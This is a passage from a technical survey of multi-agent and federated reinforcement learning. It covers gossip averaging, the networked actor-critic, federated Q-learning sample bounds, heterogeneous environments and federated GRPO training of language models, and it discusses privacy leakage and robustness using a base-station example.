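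These figures probably overstate how well independent learning works for separate operators, because the "independent" agents in this study all shared one network. Su and colleagues rule out parameter sharing in decentralised learning, since someone usually has to collect the parameters. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes agents with a shared network as centralised. It notes that agents with separate networks can specialise more but usually need more training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* likewise finds that independent methods perform best when agents share parameters and have similar roles.

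Central learning can also do worse than independent learning. Atif and Atif had two predators chase two prey on a grid, and compared independent Q-learning with a central table of joint actions. After 200,000 training episodes, teams with the central table did worse as predators and as prey, on a small grid and a larger one. A central table has 25 joint actions to learn in each state, compared with five actions for an independent agent.

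In the main comparison, each central agent averaged over its partner's actions. When the predators instead took the best joint action together, they caught faster prey in 23.7 steps rather than 40.8, but only on the small grid with unlimited stamina. On the larger grid, this team had never tried its supposedly best joint action in 80% to 94% of the situations it met. A single predator could catch prey alone, so the game required little teamwork. Atif and Atif found that the winner on the larger grid could depend on how the program broke ties between equally good actions, so small differences between methods call for caution.

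### When the agents want different things

So far, all agents have received the same reward, but three rival operators would each have their own. Jiang and colleagues note that agents cannot pursue the sum of their rewards if they cannot see each other's rewards, so each pursues its own and the realistic goal becomes a Nash equilibrium. In the two-station example, the equilibrium is for both stations to transmit, and a better learning algorithm would not change this.

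Even finding an equilibrium can be hard. For games in general, the problem is PPAD-complete, and nobody knows a fast algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem. Researchers therefore either study restricted classes of games or accept a weaker goal.

One restriction is to potential games, where a single function, the potential, changes by exactly as much as an agent's own return whenever that agent alone changes its policy. A game with a shared reward is a potential game whose potential is the team's return. Whenever one agent alone changes its policy to improve its own return, the potential rises. If there are finitely many deterministic policies, these improvements must eventually stop, and they can only stop at a Nash equilibrium.

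Decentralised Q-learning, which Jiang and colleagues describe in their survey, turns this argument into an algorithm. The agents keep their policies fixed for a long phase while they estimate their Q-values. At the end, an agent whose policy is already a best reply keeps it, and any other agent either keeps its policy or switches at random. Because agents sometimes keep a policy they could improve, sooner or later only one agent switches, which breaks cycles such as the one between the two −30 cells. With long enough phases, the agents converge to a Nash equilibrium with high probability. A later version lets each agent run phases of its own length, within limits, so the agents do not need to synchronise. The equilibrium may still be poor, such as the 7 in the climbing game.

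V-learning works in any game with a fixed number of steps, but aims for a weaker kind of equilibrium. Each agent estimates the value of each state at each step, and picks its actions with an algorithm designed for rewards that may change in any way. The result is a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint plan that may use shared random signals and that no agent would gain by abandoning in advance for a policy of its own. To get within ε of it, V-learning needs on the order of

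H⁵ · S · A / ε²

episodes, where H is the number of steps, S the number of states and A the largest number of actions that any one agent has. For the 27 base stations, A is 10 rather than 10^27. But the agents must save their policies from training and combine them afterwards to get the final plan, and the combined plan needs the shared signals.

Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023) studied a stronger goal, in which all agents run an algorithm independently and each has no regret, meaning that in the long run it does about as well as with the best fixed policy in hindsight. They proved that, unless PPAD problems have fast solutions, no fast algorithm achieves this in every game with several states, even if the game is known and has only a few players. If the game is unknown, the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially with the number of players, however much computing power is available.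 The result does not contradict V-learning, whose guarantee is about the plan assembled after training. It also applies when one central program controls all the agents, so decentralisation does not cause the difficulty.

### What the others can still see

Independent learning sends no trajectories, gradients or parameters during training, so nobody can intercept them or reconstruct data from them. This is an advantage but not a mathematical privacy guarantee, because an agent's actions still affect the other agents, which can draw conclusions from its behaviour.

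The shared reward can reveal other agents' actions. In the climbing game, when A plays 1 or 2, each possible reward matches exactly one of B's actions. If A plays 2 and receives 6, for example, it knows that B played 3. Real operators would first have to compute such a reward from everyone's figures. The proofs for I2Q and best possible Q-learning also assume that every agent sees the full state, which for base stations would include the traffic in rivals' cells.

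An operator that uses only its own measurements and reward avoids these disclosures but loses the guarantees of reaching the best joint policy. Agents can keep some of the benefits of cooperation by exchanging a few chosen quantities with their neighbours.

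## How can agents in one environment coordinate by exchanging messages with neighbours?

Networked agents send messages only to their neighbours on a communication graph, with no central server to collect them. The graph need not match which agents affect each other. For example, two base stations that interfere with each other may have no communication link. Information the whole group needs must pass from neighbour to neighbour, and most methods do this by gossip averaging.

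### Averaging without a server

Suppose three agents form a line, 1–2–3, and hold the numbers 9, 0 and 0. Their task is to compute the average, 3. In each round, every agent sends its number to its neighbours, then replaces it with a weighted average of its own number and those it received. With weights listed for agents 1, 2 and 3 in that order, agent 1 uses (2/3, 1/3, 0), agent 2 uses (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and agent 3 uses (0, 1/3, 2/3).

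| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 4.33 | 3 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 3.08 | 3 | 2.92 |

After the first round, each agent's distance from 3 shrinks by a third every round. The total stays at 9 because the weights that the agents place on any one number add up to one. The agents use Metropolis weights. Two neighbours give each other's numbers a weight of 1/(1 + m), where m is the larger of their two neighbour counts, and each agent gives the remaining weight to its own number. An agent can therefore set its weights without knowing the whole graph.

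Averaging does not make the numbers private. Agent 2 received the raw 9 in the first round. Agent 3 receives no messages from agent 1, but it can work out the 9 too. It received 0 from agent 2 in the first round and 3 in the second. If it knows the weights, it can infer that this 3 is the average of agent 1's number and two zeros. To prevent this, agents have to add noise to their messages or encrypt the sums.

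### A critic that neighbours build together

In the two-station example, independent learners both transmit because each station sees only its own reward. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents*, used gossip averaging to let each agent learn what its actions do to everyone's rewards. The agents aim for the highest long-run reward averaged over the whole group. Each has its own policy, the actor, and its own copy of a joint action-value function, the critic. One step of learning goes as follows:

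1. Every agent observes the full state and the actions of all agents. It also receives its own reward, which it keeps to itself.
2. It computes its critic's error, r − μ + Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a). Here r is its reward, μ is a running average of its past rewards, and a and a′ are joint actions.
3. It adjusts the critic's parameters to shrink that error.
4. It adjusts its policy using an advantage: the critic's value for the joint action, minus the average value over the agent's own possible actions while the others' actions stay the same.
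5. It sends the adjusted critic parameters to its neighbours and averages what it holds with what it receives.

The averaging is easiest to justify for a linear critic, whose output is a sum of features of the state and joint action, each multiplied by a parameter. All agents observe the same state and joint action, so their critics use the same features, and the average of the critics changes exactly as a single critic would if it were trained on the average reward. For example, if three agents receive rewards of 9, 0 and 0 for the same joint action, their critics change by different amounts, and gossip moves them towards the critic that a reward of 3 would produce.

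As a result, station B now learns to stay silent when A transmits, although transmitting would raise B's own rate from 0 to 1.22. The average of the two stations' rates is 1.32 when both transmit and 1.73 when A transmits alone. If B has been transmitting half the time, the expected average while A is on is 1.525, so B's advantage for transmitting is 1.32 − 1.525, or about −0.2.

Zhang and colleagues proved that if the policies stay fixed and the critics are linear, every agent's critic converges with probability 1 to the one that a central learner would find from the average reward. If the policies change much more slowly than the critics, the policies also converge, to a point near a local optimum when the linear critic is accurate enough. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded, that every policy gives each action some chance in every state, and that the graph connects the agents on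 average over time. It does not show how fast the critics and policies converge, and a local optimum may be poor, like the payoff of 7 in the climbing game.

The agents do not send their rewards or policies, and Zhang and colleagues describe this as preserving privacy, but a neighbour may still be able to work out the rewards. In the line of three, agent 2 is agent 1's only neighbour, so it knows everything that goes into agent 1's average and can calculate agent 1's critic just before an update. It then receives the critic just after the update. Suppose a parameter moves from 2.0 to 2.3, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a feature value of 1. The error was then 0.3 / (0.1 × 1) = 3. Agent 2 can compute both Q-values in the error and remove them to get r − μ. If μ started at a known value such as zero, agent 2 can recover each of agent 1's rewards in turn.

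The policies are not secret either, since any agent that sees all states and actions can count how often a rival takes each action in each state. The full state also includes the traffic in rivals' cells.

### Value propagation

Qu, Mannor and colleagues (2019), in *Value Propagation for Decentralized Networked Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a guarantee that also covers neural networks. Their method turns learning into one optimisation problem that neighbours solve together. They start by giving the agents a small bonus for acting randomly, whose size is λ. The best value function V and the best policies then satisfy, for every state and joint action,

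V(s) = average reward + γ · E[V(s′)] − λ · Σ log πᵢ(aᵢ | s)

where E is the average over possible next states and πᵢ is agent i's policy. The agents look for the V and the policies that make the squared mismatch between the two sides as small as possible.

Random next states get in the way. Suppose the right value of a state is 5, because the next state is worth 0 or 10 with equal probability, with no reward and no discounting. Every sample shows a mismatch of 5 in one direction or the other, so the average squared mismatch is 25 even though the estimate is correct. Qu and colleagues avoid this with the identity

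x² = max over ν of (2νx − ν²)

For x = 3, the maximum is 9, at ν = 3. The mismatch x is not squared on the right-hand side, so errors in opposite directions cancel. A second function learns the best ν for each state and joint action. During training, V and the policies minimise the expression while the second function maximises it.

V depends on everyone's rewards, so each agent keeps its own copy of V and of the second function, and the problem requires neighbours' copies to be equal. In each round, the agents sample stored experience, take a gradient step using their own rewards, and mix their copies with their neighbours'. Each link also has a running total of the disagreement between its two agents' copies, which acts as a penalty that grows until the copies agree. As in the networked actor-critic, each agent must see the full state and the joint action but keeps its rewards and policy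 parameters local, with the same weaknesses.

Qu and colleagues proved that the distance to a stationary point, where small changes no longer help, shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T steps. The proof covers neural networks whose gradients change smoothly. It assumes that the data are collected in advance, that the inner maximisation is solved accurately, and that batch size grows with √T, so 10,000 steps need batches of about 100 samples.

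The formula expresses the value of a joint action as a constant plus one term for each agent, so, like value decomposition networks, it can be exact only if the true joint value is such a sum. On the same evenly mixed data, it also makes both stations transmit.

In a test on random problems with 32 states and 10 or 20 agents, value propagation reached almost the same reward as a version with a central node that collected all rewards, but took longer. In a second test, 8 or 16 agents had to reach their own landmarks without colliding. Value propagation learned much faster than the same method without communication, and beat independent Q-learning and the networked actor-critic. Qu and colleagues suggest it beat the actor-critic because it can reuse old data. Agents whose policies saw only their own and their neighbours' positions did worse than agents that saw everything, but better than agents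 that saw everything and did not communicate.

Agents can also exchange gradient estimates. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Decentralized Natural Policy Gradient with Variance Reduction for Collaborative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used gradient tracking, in which each agent keeps an estimate of the group's average gradient. In every round, it averages this estimate with its neighbours' and adds the latest change in its own gradient. If three agents in a line have gradients of 9, 0 and 0 that barely change, their estimates go to 6, 3 and 0, then to 5, 3 and 1, and on towards 3. In their proof, doubling the number of agents halves the number of iterations needed. But each agent holds and passes on a copy of the whole joint policy, so policies do not stay private, and the agents still need to see the full state and all actions. The method also works when agents learn one policy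 for different tasks.

### When agents see only part of the state

Averaging critics works because they all receive the same input. If each agent sees only its own observation, the same parameters produce different values for different agents, and the average critic no longer estimates the team's value.

*Networked Agents in the Dark* (Varela, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) lets agents average value targets as well as parameters. After an episode, each agent computes a target for every time step by adding its own reward to its critic's discounted estimate of future rewards. The agents average these targets with their neighbours over K rounds of gossip, and each then trains its critic and policy using the averages. From time to time, they also average the parameters of their critics and policies. With K = 0 and no parameter averaging, they are independent learners. After training, each agent acts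 without communicating.

The experiments used small games in which the links between agents changed at random every round. In foraging, agents collect fruit that may be too heavy for one agent alone. In spread, three agents each head for a landmark without colliding, and in tag, three slow predators chase a faster prey. The table shows the best average return over ten runs.

| Training | Foraging (hard) | Spread | Tag |
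|---|---|---|---|
| Central critic | 0.53 | −92.19 | 26.63 |
| Gossip on targets, critics and policies | 0.52 | −91.96 | 26.09 |
| Gossip on critics only | 0.41 | −93.49 | 19.63 |
| Independent | 0.45 | −94.39 | 19.10 |

Gossip on critics only, as in the networked actor-critic, did worse than independent learning in foraging, which is consistent with the argument about inputs. Adding gossip on targets to gossip on critics improved results in both games that Varela and colleagues examined closely, and by much more in tag. A Q-learning version gained less, scoring 15.77 in tag against 15.54 for independent learners and 23.27 for value decomposition networks.

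The operators would no longer have to reveal their observations, but they would reveal more about their rewards. In the first round of gossip, a neighbour receives an unmixed target for every time step, and each target contains that step's reward. Averaging policies also requires all agents to have the same kinds of observations and actions, and it gives every neighbour a copy of the policy.

In *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications* (Shaik, Wang and Smereka, 2026), at every time step each agent sends its neighbours a list of features drawn from its observation. Each neighbour combines the lists it receives, using learned weights that favour the most useful senders, and passes on the result. After several hops, an agent has a summary of distant parts of the team, which it feeds into its policy and critic along with its own observation. Each agent trains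 with PPO on its own data. Neighbours average only the parameters of the network that combines messages, and a penalty discourages them from forming different summaries. The method needs a connected communication graph and a reward that is shared by all agents or averaged across them.

In nine of ten StarCraft battles, Shaik and colleagues' method won at least as often as the best of three CTDE methods. In a hard battle with a mixed team of ten, it won 98.9% of the time, against 91.2% for the best CTDE method. In a battle of 25 against 25, it won 95.3% of the time, while MAPPO won every time. Shaik and colleagues took the other methods' scores from earlier papers, so small differences mean little. The comparison also favours their method, because its agents exchange messages during the battle while CTDE agents act alone. When they cut the agents' range from 9 units to 4, a team of six facing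 eight enemies won 77% of battles with one hop and 84% with three or six.

Exchanging these messages uses a lot of bandwidth. If each of the 27 base stations sent 128 features to six neighbours 50 times a second, as 32-bit numbers, one hop would take about 33 megabits per second, around 13 times as much as sending all the stations' raw experience to a central trainer. The messages must also arrive before every decision. Shaik and colleagues acknowledge that central training needs less communication when every agent can reach the centre directly, but argue that this advantage disappears when data must cross many hops. The messages would also carry features computed from an operator's observations outside its network for as long as the system runs.

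### Looking only a few hops away

*Distributed Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning under Coupled Policies* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) relies on agents' influence on one another fading with distance. If an agent affects only its neighbours at each step, an agent five hops away takes several steps to affect it, and the discount factor shrinks later effects. Each agent can then ignore rewards from beyond a certain distance.

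The agents also have to obey limits, such as a cap on transmissions. Each agent has a multiplier that sets the penalty for breaking its limit, and this multiplier rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under. The agents first update their multipliers, then improve their policies using both rewards and penalties. Each policy depends on the states and policy parameters of nearby agents.

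In a simulation, 25 transmitters on a 5 × 5 grid shared 16 access points, and a packet could get through only if no other transmitter used the same access point at the same time. Over 16 runs, the method delivered more packets than both a scalable method whose policies ignore the neighbours' parameters and a version of MAPPO with limits, and it was the first to get back within budget. The proof guarantees only that the policies approach a stationary point, so the evidence that agents stay within their budgets comes from the simulation.

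The grid is so small that communication is barely local. Each agent receives states and actions from up to two hops away and rewards from up to three. Transmitters that share an access point, including diagonal ones, are neighbours, so the central agent receives the states and actions of all 25 agents. The theorem also bounds the error from ignoring distant rewards, but with the simulation's settings the bound is more than four times the largest value the gradient could have, so it is uninformative here.

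Dai and colleagues have agents exchange policy parameters and multipliers only with direct neighbours, which they present as a way to limit exposure. But each agent also keeps an estimate of every other agent's parameters and passes it on, and they prove that these estimates converge to the true values. In the long run, every operator would therefore know every other operator's policy. They leave differential privacy to future work.

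### Slow graphs, lost messages and lies

How quickly agents agree depends on the shape of the graph. In the line of three, the largest remaining disagreement shrinks by a third each round, a fraction called the spectral gap. If the 27 base stations formed a line with Metropolis weights, the gap would be about 0.0045, and they would need about 510 rounds to cut the slowest-fading disagreement to a tenth. Linking the two ends to form a ring would reduce this to about 127 rounds. If every station were linked to every other, one round would be enough, but that would take 351 links. The speed that value propagation guarantees also depends on the spectral gap. A method that gossips once per step on a sparse graph therefore learns from critics that lag behind the rewards of distant agents.

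Gossip can still work when links come and go. If the two links in the line take turns, the numbers 9, 0 and 0 become 4.5, 4.5 and 0, then 4.5, 2.25 and 2.25, and they still approach 3, although the three agents are never all connected at once. If the link between agents 2 and 3 fails permanently before it is used, agents 1 and 2 settle at 4.5 and agent 3 stays at 0.

A message lost in only one direction causes a subtler error. Suppose agent 1's first message never arrives, and agent 2 puts the missing weight on its own number. Agent 1 drops to 6 while agent 2 stays at 0. The total is now 6, and the agents agree on 2. The proof by Zhang and colleagues still holds under such losses if they balance out on average, and fresh rewards gradually replace old errors. Dai and colleagues use push-sum, a protocol designed for one-way links. Each agent sends a weight along with its value and divides the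 value by the weight, which corrects for agents that receive more than their share. In their simulation, the estimates converged even though one-way links switched on and off in a fixed pattern. They leave random message loss to future work.

A dishonest neighbour is harder to handle. Zhang and colleagues argue that a central controller makes a system less robust to malicious attacks, but their theorems assume that every agent follows the algorithm. If agent 3 ignores its neighbours and sends 12 in every round, agents 1 and 2 keep averaging and both drift to 12. In the same way, a single agent can pull the whole group to any number by sending that number in every round.

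An operator can also follow the protocol exactly but lie about its reward. When both stations transmit, station B's rate is 1.22. If B trains its critic as though that rate were above 2.04, the total appears to exceed the 3.46 that A gets by transmitting alone, and the averaged critics favour letting both transmit. A can see that B is transmitting but cannot check B's rewards, because they are private.

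## How can agents in separate environments learn together without pooling data?

Agents run by operators in separate countries do not affect one another, so they do not need to exchange messages to coordinate, as networked agents do, but they can still learn faster from one another's experience. In federated reinforcement learning, each agent trains on its own data and sends model updates to a server, which averages them and returns the result. Cheruiyot and colleagues note that agents can also do without a server if each sends its updates to all the others. In the simplest version, all agents have the same states, actions and rewards. Agents with different rewards need other methods.

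### One round

Suppose K agents each hold a Q-table for the same task. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe a natural form of federated Q-learning, in which one round goes as follows:

1. The server sends its current table to every agent.
2. Each agent applies the Q-learning rule E times to its own copy, using its own experience.
3. Each agent sends its whole table back.
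4. The server averages the tables entry by entry. If three agents hold 4.3, 4.1 and 3.9 for the same state and action, the new entry is 4.1.

Federated policy gradient replaces the table with the parameters θ of a policy. During its local steps, an agent runs the policy, estimates the advantage of each action it took, and changes the parameters by

α · average of [ advantage · gradient of log π(a | s) ]

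Here α is the learning rate, and the gradient is the direction that makes action a likelier in state s. The agents upload their new parameters, and the server computes

θ ← w₁ · θ₁ + w₂ · θ₂ + … + w_K · θ_K

where the weights add up to one. Plain federated averaging gives every agent the same weight, or a weight proportional to its amount of data.

An upload contains no states, actions or rewards, and it can be small. A base station that uploaded Nasir and Guo's network once an hour would send about a 300th as much data as one that sent its raw experience. But the server can compare the model it sent with the one it got back and infer something about the agent's experience, as a neighbour can from a critic in a gossip network. If one entry in a value table moves from 4 to 4.1 after a single local step with a learning rate of 0.1, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state must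 have been 5.

Federated learning keeps trajectories local, but that does not guarantee privacy, because agents still share updates. Researchers have reconstructed training data from shared gradients, an attack called gradient inversion, and none of the theorems below limits what an observer can infer from the updates.

### Linear speedup

Ideally, K agents learning together would each need only 1/K of the samples that one agent needs alone, a linear speedup. Khodadadian, Sharma and colleagues proved this speedup in 2022 for federated Q-learning with agents that learn from trajectories in identical environments. In *The Sample-Communication Complexity Trade-off in Federated Q-Learning*, Salgia and Chi (2024) consider that their bound overestimates how quickly the number of samples grows with the difficulty of the problem. Woo, Joshi and Chi tightened the bound in 2023.

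Their main theorem assumes that all agents face the same environment, that the states and actions are few enough for a table, and that every agent has a simulator. At each step, the simulator gives the agent a fresh random next state for every state and action. The learning rate must be small and the rounds short. With rewards between 0 and 1, every entry of the final table is then within ε of the correct value, with high probability, after about

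S · A / ( K · (1 − γ)⁵ · ε² )

samples per agent, leaving out constants and logarithms. S and A are the numbers of states and actions.

The K in the denominator is the speedup. But a single agent using ordinary Q-learning needs only about S · A / ((1 − γ)⁴ · ε²) samples, so the bound guarantees a gain only if K exceeds about 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 agents for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

Agents in a simulator can jump to any state, but an operator's agents usually cannot. Woo, Joshi and Chi also studied agents that explore with their own policies. Together, these agents need to try every action in every state, but no single agent has to try them all. The server gives more weight to entries from agents that tried that action in that state more often, so a station with quiet nights can fill gaps left by a station that is always busy.

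### Samples against rounds

If agents sent all their data to the server, they would need the fewest samples but the most communication. Longer rounds reduce communication, but only up to a point. With γ = 0.9, 20 agents and a learning rate of 0.001, the theorem allows at most 14 local steps per round.

This limit exists because averaging cannot remove the overestimation that occurs when each agent takes a maximum over its own noisy estimates. Suppose two actions are both worth 5, and each agent's estimate of each action is 4 or 6 with equal probability. Q-learning uses the higher of the two estimates, which is 5.5 on average. If 100 agents each take their own maximum and the server averages the results, the answer is still about 5.5. If the server averages the tables first, both estimates are close to 5, and so is their maximum. Agents that rarely communicate keep building on their own inflated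 values.

Salgia and Chi proved that, whatever schedule the agents choose, the error does not improve with the number of agents unless they communicate at least about 1/(1 − γ) times. They also designed a method that needs only about that many rounds and the fewest possible samples. It uses variance reduction, in which agents use a large batch of samples to evaluate one reference table and then estimate only the smaller changes from it.

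The table shows the formulas' values for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. It leaves out constants and logarithms, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Method | Agents | Samples per agent, for each state and action | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1 | 1,000,000 | none |
| Variance-reduced Q-learning | 1 | 100,000 | none |
| Federated Q-learning | 20 | 500,000 | 200 |
| Salgia and Chi's method | 20 | 5,000 | 10 |

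With plain federated Q-learning, each of twenty agents needs five times as many samples as a single agent using a better algorithm. An operator should therefore compare a federation with the best single-agent method available, not with the same method run by one agent.

### Average rewards and learning on the job

A base station runs for years, so its operator may care more about the average reward per step than about a discounted total. Jiao, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning*, keep the discounted rule but multiply each reward by 1 − γ and raise γ towards 1 during training. Let h be the largest difference that the starting state can make to the total reward in the long run. Each agent then needs about

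S · A · h³ / ( K · ε³ )

samples, and the agents need about h/ε rounds, however many of them there are. With h = 5 and ε = 0.1, 25 agents need about 5,000 samples each for every state and action, and about 50 rounds.

Those samples guarantee an accurate estimate of the best possible average reward, but not a policy that achieves it. The bound for finding a policy within ε of the best average grows with the fifth power of h/ε, which gives 12.5 million samples per agent in the same example. Both results again assume identical environments and a simulator.

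In *Provably Efficient Federated Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Liang, Zhang and Xue, 2026), agents learn while they work, in episodes of H steps, rather than from a simulator. The method, Fed-LSVI, replaces the table with d known features of each state-action pair and assumes that rewards and next-state probabilities are linear in those features. The agents can then estimate Q-values by linear regression, which needs only two totals for each step of the episode. One is a d × d matrix that records which features the agent has seen. The other is a list of d numbers that combines the features with the rewards and the estimated values of the next states.

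The agents send these totals one step at a time, starting with the last step of the episode. The server solves the regression for that step and returns the result, which the agents use to compute the totals for the step before. If they sent everything at once, each regression would rely on outdated values for the next step. With 10 features and 20 steps, an agent uploads 2,200 numbers per synchronisation, but this takes 20 sequential exchanges.

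Agents synchronise only when new data would change the matrices substantially, which happens often at first and rarely later. The number of communication rounds therefore grows logarithmically with the number of episodes. Going from a thousand episodes to a million roughly doubles the communication, whereas if agents sent raw trajectories, it would grow a thousandfold.

Liang and colleagues measure success by regret, the total reward that all agents lose during learning compared with the best policy. They proved that it is at most about

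√( K · d³ · H⁴ · T )

up to constants and logarithms. Spread over K · T episodes, the loss per episode shrinks as 1/√(K · T), so four times as many agents reach the same average loss in a quarter of the episodes. The guarantee takes a long time to become useful. With 10 features and 20 steps, the formula brings the average loss down to 1, out of a possible 20, after 160 million episodes across all agents.

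Totals over a few episodes can be very close to the raw data, although Liang and colleagues describe exchanging them as respecting the privacy constraints of federated learning. If a round lasts only one episode, the matrix for each step is the outer product of one feature vector with itself, and the server can recover that vector up to sign.

### When the environments differ

Streets, buildings and customers differ from city to city, so the agents' environments will rarely be identical. *On the Convergence Rates of Federated Q-Learning across Heterogeneous Environments* (Wang, Yang and Su, 2024) studies agents with the same rewards but different probabilities of moving between states. It measures the difference by κ, the largest gap between one agent's probability of a transition and the average over all agents. Together, the agents try to learn the Q-function of the average environment.

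A version of their two-state example shows what goes wrong. State 1 pays a reward of 1 and state 2 pays nothing, there is only one action, and γ is 0.9. Agent A always stays in its current state, and agent B always switches to the other. Alone, A would learn values of 10 and 0 for the two states, and B would learn 5.26 and 4.74. In the average environment, both next states are equally likely, and the correct values are 5.5 and 4.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the averaged table settles at these values:

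| Local steps per round | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.50 | 4.50 |
| 10 | 5.73 | 4.27 |
| 50 | 6.60 | 3.40 |
| Until each agent has converged | 7.63 | 2.37 |

If the agents average their tables after every step, the averaged table changes exactly as a single table would in the average environment. If they take more local steps between averages, each agent builds on its own earlier changes and drifts towards the values it would learn alone, and averaging those values does not give the solution for the average environment.

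A lower learning rate reduces the error. With 10 local steps and a rate of 0.01, the value of state 1 settles at 5.52, but learning is ten times slower. Wang and colleagues proved that, with learning rate α, differences between environments add at most

14 · γ² · α · (E − 1) · κ / (1 − γ)²

to the error. This is zero if the agents average after every step or if their environments are identical. The agents can therefore still reach the correct table by lowering α as the planned training time grows, but they may lose the speedup. Their result guarantees a linear speedup as long as

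K · (E − 1) ≤ 55 · log(S · A · K / δ) / ( κ · γ² · ε · (1 − γ)² )

where the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − 3δ. Above this threshold, the number of samples each agent needs is about S · A · κ · E / ((1 − γ)³ · ε), which does not contain K. More agents no longer help, and longer rounds cost more samples.

For 20 agents in mazes with 25 cells and four actions (κ = 0.1, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.01), the threshold allows about 414,000 local steps per round, but the theorem also requires more than ten trillion steps in total. The constants are too loose for choosing E in practice, though the scaling is useful, since doubling the number of agents roughly halves the local steps allowed per round.

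Wang and colleagues also showed that a better proof would not remove the slowdown. In two-state environments like the one above, with a constant learning rate, the error cannot shrink faster than in proportion to E / ((1 − γ) · T), where T is now the number of steps. In experiments with 20 random mazes, the error fell quickly at first, then rose again and levelled off, unless the learning rate was very small. Changing the learning rate at the turning point sped up learning.

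Even if a federation converges perfectly, it learns values for an environment that may not exist. Agent A would learn values of 5.5 and 4.5, although the correct values for its own environment are 10 and 0.

### Giving some agents more weight

Averaging can also waste effort on agents that have nothing left to learn. Tun, Thwal and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Easy Clients*, trained eight simulated robots to reach a goal in a small arena without a map. Four robots trained in empty arenas, two among 20 randomly placed pillars, and two among 25 pillars in a grid. The robots in empty arenas soon mastered the task, but under plain averaging they still supplied half of the shared policy.

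In the new method, FedDIA, each robot tests the policy it receives, trains it, and tests it again. It uploads the policy's parameters and the average return from each test, and keeps its critic. The server rescales the robots' improvements so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest 1, counting any decline as no improvement. It rescales difficulty in the same way, treating a low return before training as a sign of a hard environment. Each robot's score is

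improvement · (1 + difficulty)

and its weight is proportional to e raised to the power of its score. Suppose three robots score 180, 120 and 60 before training, and 181, 126 and 75 afterwards. Their weights are then about 10%, 17% and 73%.

The table shows the percentage of attempts in which the final policies reached the goal. The robots never trained in the mixed arena, which combined random and grid pillars, or in the arena divided by walls with gaps.

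| Training | Empty | Random | Grid | Mixed | Walls | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One robot alone, random pillars | 95.6 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 48.3 | 67.5 | 68.8 |
| Equal weights | 99.2 | 73.1 | 61.4 | 49.4 | 60.2 | 68.7 |
| Weights by return | 99.9 | 64.1 | 35.9 | 33.7 | 55.6 | 57.9 |
| FedDIA | 98.5 | 77.4 | 75.1 | 59.7 | 66.8 | 75.5 |

Weighting robots by their returns worked worse than weighting them equally, because it favoured the robots with the easiest arenas. One robot that trained alone among random pillars did as well as eight robots with equal weights. It did much worse in a simulated warehouse, where it reached the goal 38.3% of the time, compared with 49.4% for equal weights and 61.6% for FedDIA.

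The evidence for including difficulty is weaker than that for the method as a whole. In a smaller test with four robots, scoring by improvement alone gave a success rate of 29.6% and the full score gave 36.4%, but results varied by seven or eight points between runs. A slightly larger bonus for difficulty lowered the rate to 22.4%. Testing the received policy made each round about 15% longer.

Tun and colleagues also replaced one robot's actions with random ones during training. FedDIA still reached 75.6%, while equal weighting fell to 55.0%. The faulty robot's reported results were accurate, though. A rival operator could falsely report a large improvement and receive most of the weight, and the server could not check the report without running the policy in that operator's environment. The two returns also reveal how well the shared policy works at each site, although the site's layout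 stays private.

### Training language models

Companies can use the same design to improve a language model on problems they do not want to share, such as proprietary code. The state is the prompt and the text so far, and each action adds a piece of text. *FGRPO* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a federated version of GRPO, a policy gradient method without a critic. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of four answers is right and the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58.

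These numbers are the same for an easy problem and a hard one, so the size of an update is a poor measure of how much a model has improved. FGRPO therefore has each data owner send its recent average reward along with its update. The server subtracts the owner's past average from this reward and divides the difference by the usual size of such changes. Late in training, an owner whose reward is one typical change above its average gets nearly twice the weight of an owner that has made no progress. The server also smooths its updates over several rounds.

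Each owner trains only an adapter, a set of small matrices added to a model whose other parameters stay fixed, and uploads it every round. The adapter takes up 228 megabytes for a model with 3 billion parameters and 400 megabytes for one with 11 billion. A few thousand short maths problems would usually take up less space, so federation is useful here more for keeping the data secret than for saving bandwidth.

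In the main experiments, five simulated owners held very different mixes of easy and hard reasoning problems. The 3-billion-parameter model solved 41.86% of the test problems after training with FGRPO, 38.64% with plain averaging, and 38.84% with the best competing method. For the 11-billion-parameter model, FGRPO led the best competing method by only 0.72 points, which is within the variation between runs.

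The new weights account for only part of the gain. When the server weighted owners by how much data they had but otherwise followed FGRPO, the smaller model reached 40.66%. The remaining two points over plain averaging presumably come from the smoothed updates.

The accompanying theorem does not show that uneven weights help either. It guarantees that the average squared gradient falls towards a floor, which depends on the differences between owners and on random noise. The bound on that floor contains the factor

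exp( 2 · h / τ )

where h here is the largest progress score and τ sets how evenly the server spreads the weights. With h = 3 and τ = 1.5, the factor is about 55, while equal weights would make it 1. The case for uneven weights therefore rests on the experiments.

Chen and colleagues say FGRPO preserves data privacy because prompts and answers stay with their owners. But they do not prove any limit on what the adapters and average rewards reveal, or test whether an attacker could recover an owner's problems from them.

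## How can learning be shared between agents that have different tasks?

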